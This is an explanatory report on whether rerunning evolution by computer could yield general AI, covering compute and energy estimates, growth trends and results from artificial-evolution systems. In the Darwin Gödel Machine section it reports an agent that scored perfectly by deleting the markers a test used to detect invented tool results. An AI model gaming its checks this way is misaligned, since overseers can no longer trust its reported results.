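A rerun of evolution has to work out what each animal sees, smells and bumps into before it can work out what the animal's neurons do. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to running AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, where the computer has to keep track of the board as well as the neural network. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, thought that counting only the neurons that fired probably leaves out orders of magnitude of computation, because nobody can know which neurons will fire without processing the environment first.

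Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, and gave two examples that differ roughly 100,000-fold in computing power. The video game Minecraft needs a home computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion supercomputer for weather prediction runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and it simulates only the atmosphere.

Ahuja and Schmidt put the extra computation at 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. They list the range under Sempere's name, but they calculated it themselves by multiplying the speed of one machine by the 10^16 seconds of evolutionary time. The lower figure is for Minecraft, and the upper is for Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer that peaks at 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Both are totals for all of evolution, so even the larger one adds less than one part in 10^11 to Cotra's figure. If they were rates per second, they would add at least 5 × 10^43 FLOP, or 500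 times Cotra's figure. Sempere's newer weather computer would add 6 × 10^32 FLOP, which is still negligible.

These totals are reassuring only if one machine can simulate the whole planet. A home computer running Minecraft simulates only the area around one player, and weather models divide the air into blocks kilometres wide and don't include food or predators.

One reader of Sempere's post started from a compute budget instead. Cotra's animals together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s to simulate the world would hardly change an estimate this rough. That is nearly 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface, so a ten-by-ten-metre plot would get more than the Minecraft computer provides. But the same budget gives each of Cotra's 10^21 nematodes only 4,000 FLOP/s to cover its body, the soil around it and everything it touches. Giving every nematode its own Minecraft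 computer would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, fifty million times the anchor, while giving one to each of ten billion larger animals would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the anchor.

The correction therefore depends mostly on whether the smallest animals need a detailed world. They may not, because the texture of the soil around a worm probably matters little to the evolution of reasoning. But if so, it is hard to see why the worm's neurons should count either, and worms account for almost all of Cotra's total.

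Cotra expected the environment to take less computation than the system in training, even in a rich simulated world. Programs that played video games used roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and larger programs could still improve at the same games. This comparison is less convincing for evolution, where each animal's environment includes all the other animals. Misha Yagudin, who also reviewed Sempere's post, thought an extra 10% for the environment would be within the estimate's precision, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster.

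Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's forecast, in which Lin lists three things that a rerun needs besides neurons: a complex environment, bodies to connect brains to it, and a space of possible brain designs to search. Lin thinks virtual reality is already good enough that the environment won't be a technical obstacle, though it might take a significant share of the computation.

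Defining the space of designs to search is a harder problem. Signals in a brain run backwards as well as forwards, its wiring changes during life, and its neurons seem to follow more complicated rules than the units of an artificial network. If programmers define the space too narrowly, it may contain no general intelligence, in which case no amount of compute will help. If they define it too broadly, the search may take far longer than evolution did. Lin suggests that the compute needed to try every design in turn would be an upper bound, but nobody knows how to specify the space well enough to calculate it.

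Ahuja and Schmidt had planned to estimate how much compute it would take to simulate the environment, but gave up after about twenty hours. Each way of shrinking the world changed something else. The climate inside a sealed dome depends on conditions outside it, and a smaller planet holds fewer animals, so it produces fewer mutations. They also realised that a minimal world would defeat the purpose of the anchor, because the estimate would depend on a guess about what would have been enough for evolution rather than on what evolution actually used.

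### Simulating every atom

In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the blogger Meandering Moose estimates evolution's computation by counting atoms instead of only neurons. The blogger argues that counting the brain's operations makes sense for a child's learning because the brain is what improves, but that evolution improves DNA, and a gene spreads because of everything that affects an animal's survival, including its heart, its gut and the weather. The estimate assumes 10^28 atoms in each of 10^10 people, multiplies by 10^6 to include other life and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. The post gives the answer as 10^70, but its inputs multiply to 10^60, as Ahuja and Schmidt noticed.

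Neither number is a reliable estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of 10^6 is unexplained, and that not every atom in a human body contributed to the evolution of intelligence. But one operation per second is far too few, because atoms affect one another. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds), so even one operation per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75. At the Landauer limit, with one bit erased per operation, that would take more energy than ten billion Suns give off in their lifetimes. If intelligence could evolve only in a world simulated atom by atom, rerunning evolution would never be feasible.

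### Building a simpler world

Shulman and Bostrom think this level of pessimism is unlikely to be justified. Evolution took place in a world that already existed, whereas programmers need computation to simulate every detail of a realistic one. There is also no reason to think a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. AI programs already work in abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics or tournaments of simple games. A designer could choose a setting that rewards abstract reasoning over fast reflexes or excellent eyesight. Testing a candidate there might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole natural lifetime.

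Using robot bodies would avoid the need to simulate a world, but the robots would have to evolve in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important steps of evolution this way might take millions of years.

Programmers could reasonably avoid simulating every atom by using a purpose-built world, but the more they simplify it, the weaker the evidence that the search would succeed. The main reason to believe that 10^41 FLOP might be enough is that evolution on Earth produced human intelligence with a search of about that size, in a physical world full of other animals. No search has produced general intelligence from a tournament of simple games, and the inhabitants of such a world might run out of things to learn long before they reached human level.

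### Skipping what evolution wasted

The possible savings are just as uncertain. Evolution was not aiming at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which it was an inefficient search for it:

- Parasites and immune systems evolved against each other endlessly, which used up selection on traits unrelated to intelligence.
- Mutations that are reliably fatal keep occurring.
- Many mutations have similar effects, but natural selection cannot use what happened with one to predict what another will do.
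- Species get stuck with designs that no small change improves. An engineer would notice and encourage more exploration, or set a series of intelligence tests that get harder gradually.

Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for even a rough estimate of the total savings, which they wrote could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Starting from 10^41 FLOP, these savings would leave 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The last figure is too low for any search method people have tried. One modern AI chip performs 10^16 FLOP in about ten seconds, and researchers have run evolutionary programs for far longer without producing anything like a human mind. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is more believable from a higher starting point. It would reduce the 4 × 10^51 FLOP required with the most detailed neuron model to 4 × 10^26, about the size of a large training run today.

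Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, offers a more concrete list of shortcuts. The essay imagines AI developers with 10^35 FLOP to spend, so an evolutionary search would have to be a million times more efficient than nature's. Kokotajlo suggests that the developers could

- start with large-brained land animals that already reproduce sexually;
- let animals come back to life several times, or pass parts of their trained brains to their young;
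- make big brains cheap to run, with no skull or birth canal to limit their size;
- stop wasteful contests such as the growth of ever larger antlers, raise the mutation rate, and intervene when a species gets stuck;
- reward intelligence directly, for example with monoliths that dispense food to animals that solve puzzles.

Kokotajlo compares the last idea to dog breeding, which is much faster than the evolution of wolves in the wild. Only the first idea comes with a numerical estimate, a saving of at least one or two orders of magnitude.

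Starting the simulation late might save more than that. If ten million apes, each with a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, lived through the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, their brains would perform about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude below the anchor. But the programmers would have to start with a working ape brain, and nobody knows how to write one. They would need to get it from an earlier search, whose computation would count toward the total, or from an understanding of brains, which a brute-force method is supposed to make unnecessary.

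Nobody has measured these savings, because a direct measurement would need two completed searches for the same ability, one natural and one artificial. Biologists can estimate how many generations evolution had, calculate theoretical limits on how fast selection works, and use DNA to measure how quickly species changed, but none of these methods shows what share of selection went into intelligence. Researchers can compare two search methods on an easy problem, but a shortcut that saves a factor of a hundred there might save far more, or nothing, on a hard problem.

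The shortcuts also overlap, so multiplying their savings would count some of them twice. A designer who starts with mammals has already skipped most of the history in which the other shortcuts would have helped. Cotra assumed in the forecast that better algorithms could reduce the evolution anchor by at most a factor of 10^5, to 10^36 FLOP.

A full rerun also faces an ethical objection. Natural selection works largely through early death, and 10^21 simulated animals would be alive at any time. If simulated nervous systems can feel pain, the rerun might repeat much of the suffering in natural history. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) treats the moral status of thinking machines separately from the harm they might do to people. Concern about suffering is greater for realistic animals than for programs that compete to prove theorems, which is another reason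 to prefer an abstract world.

### Energy and speed

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and draws 700 watts, which is about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Newer chips are more efficient, but training runs rarely reach a chip's top speed, so 10^12 FLOP per joule is a fair round number. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP takes 10^29 joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in about four minutes, but almost all of it misses the Earth. The table compares the energy needed with what people use each year, roughly 6 × 10^20 joules, and with the sunlight the Earth absorbs each year, 4 × 10^24 joules.

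| Efficiency | Energy for 10^41 FLOP | Time at the world's present energy use | Time with all the sunlight Earth absorbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chips | 10^29 J | 170 million years | 25,000 years |
| Human brain (10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts) | 2 × 10^27 J | 3 million years | 500 years |
| Landauer limit, 1,000 bits erased per FLOP | 3 × 10^23 J | 500 years | 4 weeks |
| Landauer limit, 1 bit erased per FLOP | 3 × 10^20 J | 6 months | 40 minutes |

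Physics permits a full rerun, but only with computers hundreds of thousands of times more efficient than today's or with an enormous energy supply. A rerun of 10^41 FLOP would fit into one year of the world's present energy use only if each FLOP erased no more than about two bits, whereas Erdil assumed 100 to 1,000. Reversible computers might avoid this limit, but nobody has built one that could do useful work at anything near this scale.

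Whether the search is feasible depends on how much computation shortcuts could save. If they saved five orders of magnitude, the search would take 10^24 joules on current chips, equal to all the sunlight the Earth absorbs in three months. If they saved ten, it would take 10^19 joules, about a tenth of the energy the United States uses in a year, which would make it a gigantic project but not an absurd one.

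A rerun also has to be fast, because each generation must wait for the one before it. To get through 10^16 seconds of history in a year, the simulation has to run about 300 million times faster than life. Even if it updated every neuron only once per simulated second, it would have about three nanoseconds for each update. Light travels about a metre in that time, and signals between chips usually take longer to arrive. Adding chips does not remove this delay, so engineers would have to simulate a much shorter history to finish within a few years.

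### How long growth in compute could continue

According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. A run of 10^27 FLOP is 14 orders of magnitude short of the anchor, and growth at that rate would close the gap in about 23 years, or by around 2050.

The starting point may be slightly too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses about 3 × 10^26 for one of Anthropic's largest models and 1.5 × 10^27 for the next one. Starting from 10^26 would add less than two years.

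These figures may also mean that growth has slowed, at least at one leading company. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If compute had grown fourfold each year from there, a run three years later would have used more than 10^27 FLOP.

Fourfold annual growth is much less plausible over 23 years. Better hardware provides only a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the rest comes from spending, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, spending would grow about a billionfold over 23 years. If a run of 10^27 FLOP costs a billion dollars today, the final run would cost about 10^18 dollars, roughly ten thousand times the world's annual economic output.

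Suppose instead that spending stops growing at a trillion dollars per run, a little under 1% of world output. Companies would reach that limit in seven or eight years, with runs of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. After that, only better hardware would increase the size of a run.

| Savings over natural evolution | Compute needed | Years if fourfold growth continues | Years if spending stops at a trillion dollars |
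|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 FLOP | 23 | 62 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 FLOP | 15 | 34 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 FLOP | 7 | 7 |

The last column assumes that hardware keeps improving at the historical rate for as long as necessary. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would fall by a factor of a million over about fifty years and then stop falling. At that price, a trillion dollars would buy roughly 10^36 FLOP. The evolutionary route would then be affordable only if shortcuts reduced the computation needed by at least five orders of magnitude, which is the most Cotra allowed for better algorithms.

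Energy might stop the trend even earlier. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 10^15 joules on current chips. If each year runs grew fourfold and chips became 1.5 times as efficient, then within about 14 years a single run would need as much energy as the world now uses in a year.

### Why effective compute does not carry over

Algorithms are improving too, by a factor of about three a year. Genewein and colleagues multiply this by the growth in hardware and spending, and round down to get their tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. At that rate, 14 orders of magnitude would take 14 years instead of 23.

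But the factor of three applies to particular methods and tasks. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. Estimates for language models range from about threefold to sixfold a year. Most of these gains came from many small improvements to the way neural networks learn.

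Improvements that help language models learn more from each page of text do not reduce the number of operations needed to simulate a worm, or the number of generations before the worm's descendants can reason. Anyone claiming tenfold growth for the evolutionary route would have to show that the compute needed to evolve the same ability falls by about two-thirds each year.

Some advances in AI would also help a rerun of evolution. Software that uses chips more fully would speed up almost any large simulation, and better learning methods could help simulated animals learn more in one lifetime. But if an estimate has already been reduced from 10^41 FLOP to allow for a cleverer search, treating the same improvements as growth in effective compute would count them twice.

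Better algorithms also give developers less reason to try simulated evolution. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. If language models keep improving with runs of around 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, few companies will want to spend ten thousand times as much on an evolutionary search that may not work.

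## Results from artificial evolution

Researchers have simulated evolution on computers since the 1950s, but on a far smaller scale than rerunning natural history would need. With random mutations, these searches have produced only small programs, and the harder ones evolved only when people also rewarded simpler steps along the way. The most impressive recent results come from systems in which a trained language model writes the mutations.

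### One generation

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, such as programs or lists of numbers, and repeats four steps:

1. Run each candidate and score it with the fitness function.
2. Choose parents, mostly from the candidates with high scores.
3. Make new candidates by changing a parent at random (mutation) or by combining parts of two parents (recombination, the equivalent of sex).
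4. Replace some or all of the old population with the new candidates.

People normally choose the fitness function, the rules for reproduction and the encoding, which determines how a genome turns into a working candidate. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, suggests that poor choices of these may explain why evolution has contributed so little to machine learning. DNA encodes a body more like a recipe than a blueprint, so one mutation can change many parts together. In early experiments with neural networks, evolution solved harder problems, and solved them much faster, with recipe-like encodings than with direct lists of connections.

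### How much a population can learn per generation

The physicist David MacKay calculated in 1999 how quickly selection can add information to a population's genes. In his model, a genome has G positions, each with a good and a bad setting, and fitness is the number of good settings. Parents have twice as many offspring as the population can hold, and the fitter half survives.

With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit per generation, because keeping half of the offspring is like getting the answer to one yes-or-no question. A genome with 10^8 positions would therefore need on the order of 10^8 generations. Stricter selection helps only a little, since keeping one candidate in a thousand gives at most ten bits (2^10 ≈ 1,000).

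With recombination, a genome of G positions can gain about √G bits per generation. Suppose half the settings are good and the parents' genes mix freely. The number of good settings then varies among the offspring with a standard deviation of √G/2, and the fitter half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The gain is about 0.4 × √G good settings, or 4,000 in a genome with 10^8 positions. Recombination speeds up the search because good settings that arise in different parents can end up in the same child. Without it, a good mutation can spread only with the rest of the genome in which it arose.

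Critics object that the model treats fitness as a simple sum, whereas in real organisms the effect of one gene depends on others. They calculate that selection adds only a small fraction of a bit per generation to any one part of an organism, even with sexual reproduction. The objection is stronger for software, because half of one working program joined to half of another usually doesn't run.

Even at one bit per generation, natural evolution could have supplied 10^12 bits over the roughly 10^12 generations since life began, while the human genome holds about 6 × 10^9. An artificial run of a thousand generations, with mutation alone and half the candidates surviving each generation, can gain only about a thousand bits, or 125 bytes.

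### When the score gives no direction

MacKay's model assumes that every good setting raises the score. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which abilities evolution can find when that isn't guaranteed. An organism faces n conditions, each on or off, and an ideal rule gives the best response to every combination. The organism's fitness is how well its responses match the ideal on average. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if mutation and selection reliably get close to any rule in it, from any starting point, with a population and a number of generations that grow only moderately with n (like n², not 2^n).

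Rules such as "respond only if conditions 1 and 4 are both on" are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. A mutation can add a condition to the rule, remove one or swap one for another, so with n conditions there are only about n² possible mutations. With 100 conditions, a population of around 10,000 can try them all. Until the rule is right, some of these mutations improve its score.

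Parity rules are not evolvable. Under a parity rule, an organism responds if an odd number of the conditions in some hidden subset are on. A guess that gets even one member of the subset wrong matches the ideal response exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. Because every wrong guess gets the same score, selection can't favor guesses that are closer to the right subset. It has to search through all 2^n subsets of the n conditions, which is about 10^30 subsets when there are 100 conditions.

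A learner that can examine individual cases needs only slightly more than 100 examples to find the same rule, because each example gives it an equation to solve. Evolution cannot do this because it uses only the total score. Valiant's result shows that some simple rules are out of reach for any search guided only by average performance. It doesn't show that gradients are better, since ordinary gradient training also averages over many examples and struggles with parity.

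Valiant proposed that natural evolution succeeds by moving through a series of targets, each made evolvable by the environment and what evolved earlier. Anyone who wants to evolve intelligence on a computer therefore needs a suitable series of targets, or an environment that supplies one.

### Uphill paths that take too long

A search can also fail when there is always a way to improve. Biologists picture fitness as a landscape in which each point is a genome, its neighbours are one mutation away, and height is fitness. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) proved that on some landscapes with only one peak and a short path to it from every point, a population still takes an extremely long time to reach the peak. This contradicts biologists' common assumption that a population soon climbs to the nearest peak.

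In these landscapes, any genome with n positions can reach the peak in fewer than n beneficial mutations. But a population that adopts whichever beneficial mutation arises first takes a number of steps that grows like e^(n^(1/3)). Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 steps for a thousand positions and 10^43 for a million. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares the effect to turning a mountain into a maze.

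Kaznatcheev also studied landscapes in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on two other genes. In some of them, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. If a standard assumption in complexity theory is correct, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak in all such landscapes, even with sex or with mutations that temporarily lower fitness.

These proofs concern the worst case, and nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature. When Kaznatcheev wrote, the largest complete landscape in a survey of experiments covered only six positions in a genome. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a 2026 review, still describes path length as underexplored. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues found that search time grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence in many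 landscapes, even when selection favours a wide range of sequences around the target. They also found that search can avoid this exponential growth if some process keeps producing new starting sequences close to the target.

A population can also keep improving without reaching a peak. In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (*Genetics*, 2019), Kaznatcheev argues that hard landscapes are what allow fitness to keep rising indefinitely. An engineer needs only a sufficiently intelligent program, which might lie far below the nearest peak. The proofs therefore don't show that artificial evolution will fail, but they do rule out a general guarantee that it will reach a peak quickly.

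### Why gradients need fewer trials

Neural networks have many adjustable numbers, called parameters, so searching by trial and error takes a lot of computation. If a network has n parameters, measuring the effect of changing each one separately takes n + 1 runs, one for the original network and one for each change. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, finds all n effects with about three times the computation of a single run. For a network with a billion parameters, backpropagation therefore takes several hundred million times less computation per training step.

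Evolution strategies reduce the number of runs by changing every parameter at once. The algorithm makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to each, scores them, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. But with n parameters, a random direction typically has only about 1/√n of its length along the gradient, or about one part in 30,000 for a billion parameters. If all the parameters matter equally, the number of copies needed to estimate the gradient well grows in proportion to n.

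That estimate is too pessimistic if only a few combinations of parameters affect the score. Gradient methods also need a score that changes smoothly, which is rare for program code because changing one character can break the program. Evolutionary methods are therefore most useful for programs and other discrete designs.

### Programs evolved by random mutation

The best-known experiment on evolving complex abilities used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues started populations of 3,600 programs that could copy themselves but do nothing else. Programs that evolved any of nine logical functions ran faster, with larger speed increases for harder functions. The hardest was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match. The shortest program the researchers could write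 for it had 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then repeated the experiment without rewards for the eight simpler functions, and EQU evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these tested more programs on average (about 21 million each, compared with 12 million in the first experiment). No particular simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve, and some mutations on the way to it were harmful when they first appeared.

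Avida shows that random mutation and selection can build something complex without a plan. People chose the rewards for simpler functions, which served as Valiant's series of targets. Choosing them was easy because it is well known how to build hard logical functions from simple ones, but nobody has a similar list for general intelligence.

The failed version fits Moravec's point that effort rises exponentially with the size of each stage. In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) made a similar calculation for a learner as capable as a person and got 170 million years, assuming that the learner needs 400 million bits, that each improvement needs 30 bits to change together, and that a billion candidates live at once. The inputs are guesses, but the result depends heavily on the size of each step. If each improvement needed 40 bits instead of 30, the search would take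 nearly 800 times as long.

Yampolskiy surveyed the field in 2018 and found no case of anyone evolving non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. The field's "human-competitive" results were optimisations of particular designs. An earlier review he quotes found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

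One of Yampolskiy's examples is AI Programmer, a system that took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi". The program still contained stray characters after the part that worked. A program that prints "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations, about a thousand times as many for a message eight and a half times as long. Both problems were easy for evolution because each correct letter can raise the score, as in MacKay's model.

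Yampolskiy gives two explanations: researchers have had far too little compute, or working programs are scattered through an enormous space with no path of small improvements between them. More hardware would solve the first problem but might barely affect the second. The work of John Koza, a pioneer of evolving programs, gives some support to the first explanation. Koza's group credited much of its progress to faster computers, and the run that produced two patentable inventions lasted 28.8 days on a 1,000-node machine, compared with 3.4 days for a typical run.

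AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google described in 2020, is the strongest later result for random mutation. It began with empty programs and used basic mathematical operations to evolve complete learning algorithms, which it scored on small image-recognition tasks. The search rediscovered linear models and then two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, then found refinements such as averaging the weights over training. Acceptable programs could be as rare as one in 10^12 even for a trivial task, and evolution's advantage over random sampling grew as tasks got harder.

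It is debatable whether this passes Yampolskiy's test, because a programmer who already knows backpropagation could write such a network quickly, while one who didn't would need much longer than an hour. Real and colleagues also made the search easier by dividing each program into three parts (setup, prediction and learning) and providing vector and matrix operations. Even so, a search with very little built-in knowledge of machine learning found a central idea of the field. That idea was more than thirty years old, and the evolved programs were nowhere near as good as the best systems of 2020.

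### Language models as the source of mutations

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name, in which a large language model replaces random mutation. The system takes a program from its database and puts it in a prompt with other successful programs and their scores. The model suggests specific changes to the code. An automatic evaluator runs the new program, and the result goes back into the database for later generations.

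The table compares it with FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that also evolved programs with language models.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can evolve | One function of up to 10 to 20 lines | Whole files with hundreds of lines |
| Model samples used | Millions | Thousands are enough |
| Time to test a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips in parallel |
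| Benefit from a better language model | None from larger models | Results improve |

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's method repeatedly takes 49, and nobody had improved on that for 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known constructions about 75% of the time and beat them about 20% of the time. Google also used it to schedule work in data centres and to speed up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on.

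The 48-multiplication result took 15 successive mutations, which allows a rough estimate of how much selection contributed. Choosing the best of 4,000 candidates gives at most 12 bits of information, so 15 such choices would give at most 180 bits, or about 22 characters of text. The mutations rewrote large parts of the program, including its optimiser, its starting values and the error it minimised. Nearly all of that code had to come from the language model, which had already learned from human programs and mathematics. The calculation leaves out information the model could use from the scores and earlier programs in its prompts, but random mutation cannot use that information.

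Selection still matters. When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolutionary loop and kept giving the model the same initial program, the results were worse. The evaluator also catches the model's mistakes, so the system can benefit from a good idea even if most are bad.

A good language model also lets the search use much more compute on each test. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. If a search tested 5,000 candidates for 100 hours each on a chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s, it would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is close to the compute Google used to train PaLM, and about 10^17 times less than Cotra's estimate for natural evolution. The total excludes the compute used to train the language model, and most of the useful knowledge comes from that training.

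People also contribute to each search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically provides the evaluator, which serves as the fitness function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules because they noticed hidden constraints only after seeing early results. AlphaEvolve works only on problems that a computer can score, which excludes those that require experiments by hand.

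Within that limit, the method has become widely useful. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company regularly uses the system to help design its AI chips, and the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache (its store of recently used data), work that had previously taken people months. The system also raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Other groups have reproduced much of the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

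The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, evolves a coding agent that edits its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, including weaker ones, and each agent chosen from it proposes and writes a change to itself. After 80 rounds, the share of real software problems the system solved on the SWE-bench test had risen from 20% to 50%. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

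The agent improved its tools and working methods, for example by making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best, but it did not change its underlying language model. The experiment also showed how selection can reward cheating. When Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how rarely they invented the results of tools they hadn't used, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect this.

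### What the recent systems change

A high final score doesn't show whether a system discovered a new idea or only adjusted an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete records of 121 runs on 16 tasks. The runs used four evolutionary systems and five language models, and produced 10,672 different programs from 18,400 model calls.

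The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed the program's structure, made it more efficient or added an outside software library were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the result.

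Some of the gains were also misleading. Ten of the tasks came from programming contests, where the systems had access to their scores on the public tests but not on the hidden final tests. Two of the four systems did worse on the hidden tests in at least 30% of the problems that Pelleriti and colleagues checked. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

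These runs had only 100 iterations each, so they may not represent the longest searches. But the short chains of edits and frequent repetition are what one would expect if the models mostly recombine what they already know. Random mutation would also need far more than four to six useful edits to produce a sophisticated program.

### Evolving the parameters of large models

Two groups have used evolution strategies to train the language models themselves. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues adjusted every parameter in models with up to several billion parameters. They used only 30 noisy copies per generation, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. The method matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on a number puzzle and other reasoning tasks.

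The simple estimate above implies that 30 random directions should reveal almost nothing about a gradient in a space with billions of dimensions. The method probably worked anyway because pretraining leaves a model close to many good solutions, so only a small number of combinations of parameters matter. If so, this success depends on earlier gradient training, and random search would do much worse from random starting values.

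Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues (2025) sped up training about a hundredfold for billion-parameter models with large populations by adding noise with a simple structure that chips can process efficiently. They also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients, using populations of more than 200,000. This is better evidence that evolution can replace gradients, but the model still learned by predicting human text. It also received a detailed score for every character it predicted, whereas natural selection acts on little more than how many descendants an animal leaves.

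### The case from open-endedness

Researchers who study open-endedness think most of these experiments leave out what made natural evolution creative. Natural evolution had no final target, and each new species changed the environment of the others, which created new problems to solve. A search with a fixed fitness function may stop when it solves its problem, or get stuck because the necessary intermediate steps don't raise the fitness score.

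In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed a different approach, which he called AI-generating algorithms. Such a system would search for neural network designs, the learning algorithms that train them, and the environments they learn in. Clune argued that this might be the fastest route to general AI, because people may never find and combine all the necessary parts by hand.

POET, a system Clune helped develop, gives some evidence for the third part. It evolves obstacle courses together with simulated walkers and sometimes moves a walker from one course to another. Walkers learned to cross difficult courses on which direct training had failed. POET produced its own series of intermediate targets, whereas in Avida people had to supply them. But it could vary only a few features of the courses, such as gaps and stumps, so it eventually ran out of new kinds of problems.

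Hannun also argues for more research on evolution, because natural evolution used far more computation than any individual's learning and because intelligence may be too complex to design by hand. Hannun suggests starting with the digital equivalent of simple multicellular organisms and letting the encoding, the scoring and the rules of reproduction evolve too. People would then have fewer choices to get wrong, but this approach requires more computation, and evolution may not improve its own methods. According to *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, mutation rates that are free to evolve usually settle too low for long-term progress in fitness landscapes with many peaks. Programs that tuned their own mutation rates did well on toy problems but got stuck on harder ones.

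Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer, and if seeing more of its past output helps the observer predict what comes later. Random noise doesn't qualify because nobody can learn to predict it, and a system that settles into a routine doesn't qualify because it stops producing anything new.

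This is a good reason not to treat the failures in Yampolskiy's survey as final, since few of those searches had an environment that kept creating new problems. But it also weakens the claim that more computation alone would be enough, because someone would first have to discover how to keep a system producing new things. Hughes and colleagues expect the quickest progress from combining open-ended search with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad human data. These models already encode some of what people find interesting, which a blind search would have to discover from scratch.

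## Agents that learn from reward without human data

Agents that began with random play and learned only from reward have become better than any human at chess and Go. Others have learned to cope with unfamiliar games in simulated worlds. All of them had a fast simulator and a reward that a computer could calculate, and their skills have carried over only to closely related tasks.

### A version of AIXI that runs on a workstation

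AIXI weighs every program that might describe its environment and plans by checking every possible future. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced the first part with context tree weighting and the second with Monte Carlo sampling, both of which can run on an ordinary workstation. Researchers call the resulting agent MC-AIXI-CTW. Hutter was a co-author, as was David Silver, who later led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

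Instead of all programs, the agent considers only prediction suffix trees. A suffix tree predicts the next bit of the agent's experience from the bits just before it. For example, one tree might put the chance of a 1 at 0.3 whenever the last two bits were 1 and 0. The agent gets these probabilities by counting. If a 0 has followed some pattern a times and a 1 has followed it b times, the estimated chance of another 1 is

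```
(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)
```

After one 0 and three 1s, that is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

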